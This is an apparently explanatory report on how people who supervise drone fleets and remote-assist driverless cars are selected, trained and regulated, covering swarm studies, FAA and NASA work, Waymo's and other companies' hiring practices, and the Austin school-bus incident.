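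The other team included Julie Adams, who later led the Wing experiment. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, the team's exercises involved up to 250 vehicles at mock towns on military bases. A commander chose a "play", as a quarterback does, and made small adjustments while the robots worked out the details. Every ten minutes, the commander reported their own workload, stress and fatigue.

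The team added physiological sensors for the final exercise, which involved more than 100 vehicles. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) used an algorithm to estimate the commander's workload from the sensor data. The estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander completed the missions, often in challenging temperatures and wind.

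Wing's pilots stayed well below overload with 76 drones. The commander had a larger swarm and also had to choose and adjust each play. Averaging workload over the whole mission would hide the short bursts of overload, when a commander is probably most likely to make mistakes. Based on the models by Ahmed's group, differences in working memory may also matter most during these bursts, so employers should test applicants for swarm command during a burst of work as well as in calmer periods.

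The exercises provide no evidence about whom to choose as a commander. The paper refers to a single commander for the team's swarm, and the university's article describes the commanders as trained without explaining how. One person's success shows that the job is possible, but that person may have been unusually able. The team helped to build the system, so it may also have given its commander far more practice and support than an ordinary soldier would get.

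### An FAA project without human participants

Before the FAA could write rules for fleet supervisors, it needed to know what skills they should have. It funded a project on this, A26, through the university alliance ASSURE. Adams also led this project. Its final report, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), reviews about 100 papers on people who operate several uncrewed aircraft. None was a field study of the kinds of missions companies have in mind. The studies involved groups of two to 20 vehicles, and most participants had neither a drone certificate nor flying experience. Only a few studies measured traits such as spatial ability, working memory or attentional control.

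The project was supposed to end by validating its predictions in a simulation with human participants. A briefing by the FAA (2021) still lists this experiment, but in September 2021 the team removed it from the plan and expanded the computer modelling.

The models covered one job in which a supervisor watches up to 100 delivery drones that work independently, and another in which a supervisor manages up to 11 aircraft that have to coordinate as they start controlled fires along a ridge. The team simulated 8,875 delivery shifts without incidents, using different fleet sizes, launch rates and breaks. The pattern of shifts and breaks had no significant effect on workload. The maximum number of drones and the number launched together often had the largest effects, but most effects were small or absent.

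These results came from the same modelling software as the Wing predictions, and the Wing researchers drew on A26 when they chose their formula. Since the Wing model predicted about three times the measured workload, regulators should not use A26's workload figures to limit fleet size. Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research* describes the Wing experiment as a follow-up to A26, so the experiment partly supplied the human data that A26 lacked.

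A26 also examined how supervisors might fail and listed nine ways to reduce the risk, including training, personnel selection, better displays and more capable drones. It concluded that all nine could help with every type of hazard and did not recommend any one over the others. Its analysis of individual errors is more useful. It found 78 possible causes of a bad decision, 18 of which involved automation. Four of the 18 were hardware or software faults, which call for repairs. The other 14 came from the supervisor's trust in the automation or understanding of it, and training or a clearer display would help more with these. Selection is harder to justify from this list, because the list does not show that some people are more prone to these errors than others.

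The report suggests that learning to recognise and assess critical situations may matter more in training than memorising facts. It names workload, situation awareness and attention as critical aptitudes, but says it is unclear which play a critical role, alone or in combination. It is odd to call workload and situation awareness aptitudes, because they describe a person's state during the task. An employer could measure them in an applicant only by having the applicant do something like the job. The report concludes that the FAA would need answers to further questions before it could introduce substantial rules for one person supervising several drones.

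### What the FAA requires

For now, a person needs a waiver to pilot several small civil drones at once, according to *GURU*. The pilot also needs a remote pilot certificate, which all six of Wing's pilots had. Getting one requires passing a written test on subjects such as airspace and weather, but not a flight test or any test of supervising several aircraft.

Part 108, the rule the FAA proposed in August 2025 for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, would change this. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the operation as a whole, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights. Neither job would require an FAA pilot certificate. The company would be responsible for making sure that its supervisors and coordinators are trained and competent.

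If the final rule keeps this approach, each company will largely decide whom to hire and how to train them. Some might ask about gaming because asking takes little effort. But the final rule could differ from the proposal, and it is late. According to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), Congress had given the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue it. On the morning of 8 December, it was still under review at the White House office that checks new regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

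One disputed provision would affect what supervisors have to watch for by giving drones priority, under certain circumstances, over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Wing's pilots relied mainly on a display of broadcast positions. These aircraft would not appear on it, so more attention or training would not help a supervisor see them there. AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, wants the FAA to require drones that can detect other aircraft whether or not they broadcast.

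### NASA's advice on hiring and training

In February 2025, NASA published a white paper that offers companies guidance, *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS*. Scheff, Sadler and colleagues (2025) wrote it with a working group from government, industry and universities, and drew on the practices of the armed forces, the Denver police and the Los Angeles fire department, among others. They note that no approved training programme for supervisors of drone fleets existed at the time.

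The paper has about four pages of recommendations on training and less than one on selection, which is reasonable given the evidence. It recommends classroom teaching, simulator sessions, flight training, practice working as a crew, and continued training on the job. Trainees should use a simulator with the real interface, practise dealing with failures, and pass proficiency checks.

Practicing on the real interface makes sense because it should shrink any advantage gamers have from being used to similar screens. The life-support experiments are evidence for failure drills, provided the drills cover several kinds of failure. Proficiency checks would show how quickly the benefit of training fades, so a company could use its own data to decide how often to give refreshers.

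The advice on gaming has weaker support. Scheff and colleagues suggest that experience with fast-action games may predict performance, and cite Wright (2017), Ferraro (2022) and Zhang (2024). Ferraro's experiment, described earlier, linked gaming to better performance, but it was small, did not assign anyone to play, and measured how often people played games of any kind. This is enough to justify testing the idea on fleet supervisors, but not screening applicants for gaming experience.

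Asking applicants about gaming would be justified only if a study showed that their answers improve on predictions of fleet performance based on a simulator session alone. This would be hard to show, because the session already reveals who notices changes quickly.

Drone companies are well placed to run such a study because they already have simulators and supervisors. They would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, so several companies might have to pool their results. Every recruit could take the same simulated shift at the end of training, with an unannounced weather change, a drone that leaves its route and a crewed aircraft that comes too close. The companies would record how long each recruit took to respond and how often they paused deliveries unnecessarily, and ask about gaming only afterwards. Repeating the shift a few months later would show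 whether any advantage for gamers lasts after everyone has learned the job.

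## Remote assistants for driverless cars

Wing's pilots watch a whole fleet, but most people who help driverless cars see a car only when its software sends a request. The request might be a yes-or-no question about the scene or a proposed path around an obstacle for the person to approve. The person answers, then waits for the next request, probably from a different car. A remote assistant therefore has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds from a few camera views, but doesn't have to remember what dozens of other vehicles are doing.

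### Assisting, driving and monitoring

A remote assistant gives advice while the car's software does the driving. A remote driver steers and brakes over a video link. A person who monitors cars watches several at once and decides when to step in.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's remote assistants neither drive its robotaxis nor monitor them continuously. Waymo, Tesla, Aurora and four other companies gave more detail in their replies to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), covers its driverless trucks.

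According to Waymo's letter, assistants do anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software can reject a suggestion, and it resolves most requests by itself before anyone answers. If a car is stuck in a lane on a fast road, a specially trained assistant can move it onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though nobody had done so outside training when the letter was written.

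As a last resort, Tesla also lets its assistants drive a car at up to 10 mph, for example to get it out of a dangerous position. This takes some skill at steering over a video link, so the evidence that gamers fly drones well by hand is a little more relevant to Tesla than to Waymo.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Nobody at Waymo tries to monitor 43 cars, so this ratio doesn't show that one person can. The number of rides is a better measure of the load. Waymo provided about 400,000 a week, or 34 for every hour that an assistant was on duty (400,000 / (70 × 168)). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their assistants help, so it is unknown how often those rides led to a request.

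A small pool of assistants works well as long as cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests far exceeded the usual number from about 5 pm, so answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of them were at dark signals.

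To illustrate with invented numbers how much working faster could have helped, suppose 70 assistants each answer three requests a minute, or 210 in all. If 250 requests arrive every minute, 400 are waiting after ten minutes, and a new one waits nearly two minutes. Assistants who worked 10% faster would cut that wait to about 50 seconds. But if 420 requests arrive every minute, a request made after ten minutes waits another ten, and the faster assistants would cut that only to about eight. Selecting or training people for speed helps with a slight overload, but a large surge requires more staff or fewer requests. Waymo's remedies were an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer.

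### Whom the companies hire

The table summarises what the seven companies told Markey about hiring and training.

| Company | Licence and driving record | Other requirements or preferences | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | US or Philippine licence; five years' clean record | Colour-blindness and spatial tests; upper-intermediate English (level B2) for staff in the Philippines | Lectures, shadowing, simulations of recorded events; a separate test for each type of request |
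| Tesla | US licence for at least three years; clean record | Prefers ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training; simulated cases |
| May Mobility | US licence; record check | Experience of remote operations; prefers experience with autonomous vehicles and a related degree | Course lasting several days; simulations; supervised work with real vehicles |
| Aurora | US licence; five years' driving history; clean record | Focus, prioritising, attention to detail, communication | Coursework, shadowing, supervised practice |
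| Motional | US licence, with a few exceptions | Background check | About 60 days, in the classroom, on a closed course and on the job |
| Zoox | Valid licence; record check | Computer and communication skills | Follows California's rules and industry recommendations |
| Nuro | US licence; clean record | Regular drug tests | Structured programme, not described in detail |

(The entry on Motional's licences comes from Markey's report. Most of the other companies also test applicants for drugs.)

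Only Motional says how long its training takes. None of the letters mentions gaming or offers evidence that people who meet a requirement make better assistants.

Some requirements, such as the ability to tell red from green, need little research to justify because assistants answer questions about traffic lights. Waymo's spatial test is harder to judge because the company doesn't say which test it uses or what score applicants need. Only one of the two spatial tests in Wright's convoy experiment predicted situation awareness, so the choice of test could matter a good deal.

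The driving licence is the most disputed requirement. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines with a Philippine licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. Markey's report argues that this training is no substitute for passing a US driving test. A licence shows that someone once knew the rules and could control a car, but an assistant mostly needs to know the rules. Motional seems to agree, since it employs a few people who can't get a licence because of a physical disability. Aurora says it requires a licence so that it can check an applicant's driving record.

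A clean driving record might mean that someone is careful, or just that they drive very little. The companies can't easily find out whether a clean record matters for the job, because they turn away applicants with bad ones.

Working conditions vary as much as hiring practices do. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Long, quiet shifts may be less of a problem for assistants, who respond to requests, than for people who have to notice trouble themselves. However, nobody appears to have compared these schedules.

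May Mobility turns requests that an assistant handled badly into training simulations, much like the failure drills in the life-support experiments. Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires more training before they return. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. An audit like this can show that Waymo trains people as it says it does, but not that the training or the entry tests lead to better answers.

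### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic to wait. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, but nobody was hurt.

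The report gives no probable cause and doesn't attribute the incident to the assistant's selection, training or interface. Markey's report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US licence or saw outdated images. The lack of a US licence seems unlikely, because the assistants with foreign licences work in the Philippines. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation unless it was much slower than usual, because Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its US centres and the stop arms were still out when the car passed.

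Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and most or all of their drivers presumably had licences. A licence evidently does not guarantee that someone will recognise a stopped school bus or wait for it.

Waymo already trains people on recordings of real events, so it could find out fairly cheaply whether the problem was the assistant or what the screen showed. It could show this event, exactly as the assistant saw it, to 100 other assistants who don't know the case. If 40 of them also answered "No", the likely cause would be the camera view or the wording of the question, and hiring more carefully would help little. If only one did, the company should look at the original assistant's training, workload or fatigue, though anyone can make an occasional slip.

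All seven companies assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. This is plausible when an assistant suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it. It is less reassuring when the software asks a question because it can't interpret the scene, since it then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and the assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. A company that wants to measure this should include the questions its software is least able to answer itself, because an assistant's errors on those are the most likely to go undetected.

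Better assistants would not have solved Waymo's wider problem with school buses. The company recalled its software in December 2025 because cars could stop for a bus and then drive past it. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator began investigating whether the software update had worked (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

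Assistants also have duties after a crash. Another NTSB report describes how an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The assistant later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo assigns this work to an experienced team based in the US. The work requires clear speech and calm under pressure, which a test of interpreting camera images would not measure.

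### Four studies of remote work on the road

None of the four studies closest to this work reports whether a trait predicts performance, though the sample in the Swedish experiments was suitable for testing whether gaming does.

*How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, by Hardin, Salvini and colleagues at Oxford, reports on questionnaires from 16 professional remote drivers at five companies and interviews with four. Eleven found remote driving more stressful than sitting in the car as a safety driver, and none found it less stressful. One driver needed six to eight weeks of training to feel completely comfortable, and another spoke of up to six months. Companies did not share their training methods, and most of the training relied on drivers' own estimates of their ability.

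Comfort is a poor test of whether someone is ready, because people can feel comfortable before they are competent. The remote drivers in the study recommended practising evasive manoeuvres and testing reaction times. Hardin and colleagues also suggest screening out people at high risk of psychological harm from the job, but they did not test a way to identify those people. The sample did not include anyone who had given up remote driving, so the stress could be worse than these drivers report. The researchers point out that assistants and supervisors may face different difficulties.

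*How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* (Rogerson, 2025) describes a Coventry University study in which experienced drivers watched between three and nine simulated self-driving cars and decided when a standby driver should step in. They did best with about five cars, and performance dropped considerably at nine. With only three, some intervened too often.

The researchers suggest that supervising three cars was not challenging enough and may have made people over-alert. People with fewer cars also have more time to look at each one, and may notice more harmless oddities that seem to call for action. Either way, an employer that tests applicants on a very small fleet could reject people who would be fine with a larger one. The test would also have to penalise needless interventions, or the most nervous applicants would get the best scores.

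People took 13 seconds on average to respond. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 175 metres in that time, so a remote assistant this slow can deal with a car that is stuck or unable to interpret a situation but can't prevent most collisions. Choosing people with slightly faster reactions would not change that.

In the Swedish experiments on remote driving, described in *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025), 114 people drove a simulated car and 18 drove a real one, with different delays between their actions and what they saw. In one of the simulator experiments, 26 people knew how long the delay was and 26 did not. The two groups drove about equally well. Those who knew about the delay described adapting to it, for example by driving more defensively, while the others blamed tiredness or stiff brakes, or thought they were improving with practice.

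With 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in performance smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. Telling operators about the delay is still useful in practice, because someone who mistakes a slow connection for tiredness may take a break when they should report a fault.

Two of the simulator experiments recruited experienced drivers and experienced gamers, but Jernberg and Andersson don't compare the two groups. Only three of the 88 simulator participants who had not been told about the delay said they noticed it, and two of them competed in e-racing. This suggests that racing games make people sensitive to delay, but Jernberg and Andersson don't report how many e-racers failed to notice it. Noticing the delay may not be an advantage, since people who detected it on their own seemed more frustrated.

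The truck study combined all three kinds of work. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), 15 employees of the truck maker Scania each supervised ten simulated trucks for about an hour and a half. They kept the trucks evenly spaced, gave one permission to cross a road marking to get round a bathtub, and drove another through a puddle that its sensors couldn't interpret.

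The participants managed these tasks after a 15-minute introduction, but most of them already worked on automated or remotely operated vehicles, so new recruits might need longer. Some were bored even in this short session. Several participants missed alarms, some of which disappeared from the top of the screen after a few seconds. Andersson and colleagues recommend more noticeable alarms that the operator has to confirm.

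### What the law requires

Germany has asked for the most formal education. Its 2022 ordinance on autonomous vehicles, as first issued, required the "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a related field, as well as a driving licence and training from the manufacturer. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off. Engineering training may help a supervisor understand a sensor fault, but there is no obvious reason it would help with recognising a school bus.

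In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the detailed requirements for operators of driverless services to later regulations. The Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, had earlier given advice on remote driving. According to Hardin and colleagues, the Commission found no law expressly requiring a driver to be inside the vehicle. It recommended specific training, regular health checks and frequent breaks, and suggested that remote drivers should work in the same country as the vehicle. Unlike the original German ordinance, this advice focuses on preparing people and keeping them fit for work.

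On 28 April 2026, California made the biggest change to its autonomous vehicle rules since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* reports. They also allow heavy driverless trucks in the state, potentially including those of companies like Aurora.

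Senator Edward J. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. In March 2026, his office announced that he was working on a bill that would cover assistants' qualifications and location (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

No published study appears to show that people who meet any of these legal requirements perform better as remote assistants. Some of the requirements may still be sensible, since a legislator can reasonably expect someone who influences a car on a public road to know the rules of that road, just as an employer can require good colour vision. Indirect requirements, such as an engineering degree or a licence from a particular country, are harder to justify because they exclude many people and companies could test the relevant knowledge directly.

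### Measuring assistants fairly

Waymo is unusually well placed to find out which requirements matter. Its system sends each request to an available assistant certified for that type of task. If the system doesn't favour particular people, assistants on the same shift with the same certification get a nearly random mix of easy and hard requests. Waymo can then fairly compare how quickly and correctly they respond, which it already measures.

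Serious errors are probably too rare to be the only measure of an assistant's performance. Suppose one assistant makes one serious error in 10,000 answers and another makes two, and each answers 100 requests a day for 200 days. They should average two and four serious errors over the year, but about 27% of the time the worse assistant would, by chance, make no more than the better one. Testing both on recordings of difficult events with known right answers would show which is better much sooner.

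Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 employees working 40 hours a week (70 × 168 / 40 = 294). That is more than three times the 85 needed for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, so Waymo could run such a study alone. It could give all its assistants the same recorded events, then check whether their scores on the spatial test, years of driving or gaming experience predict their answers. If Waymo first gave its assistants in Michigan and the Philippines the same training, comparing their answers would also provide better evidence on foreign licences than Markey or Waymo has offered.
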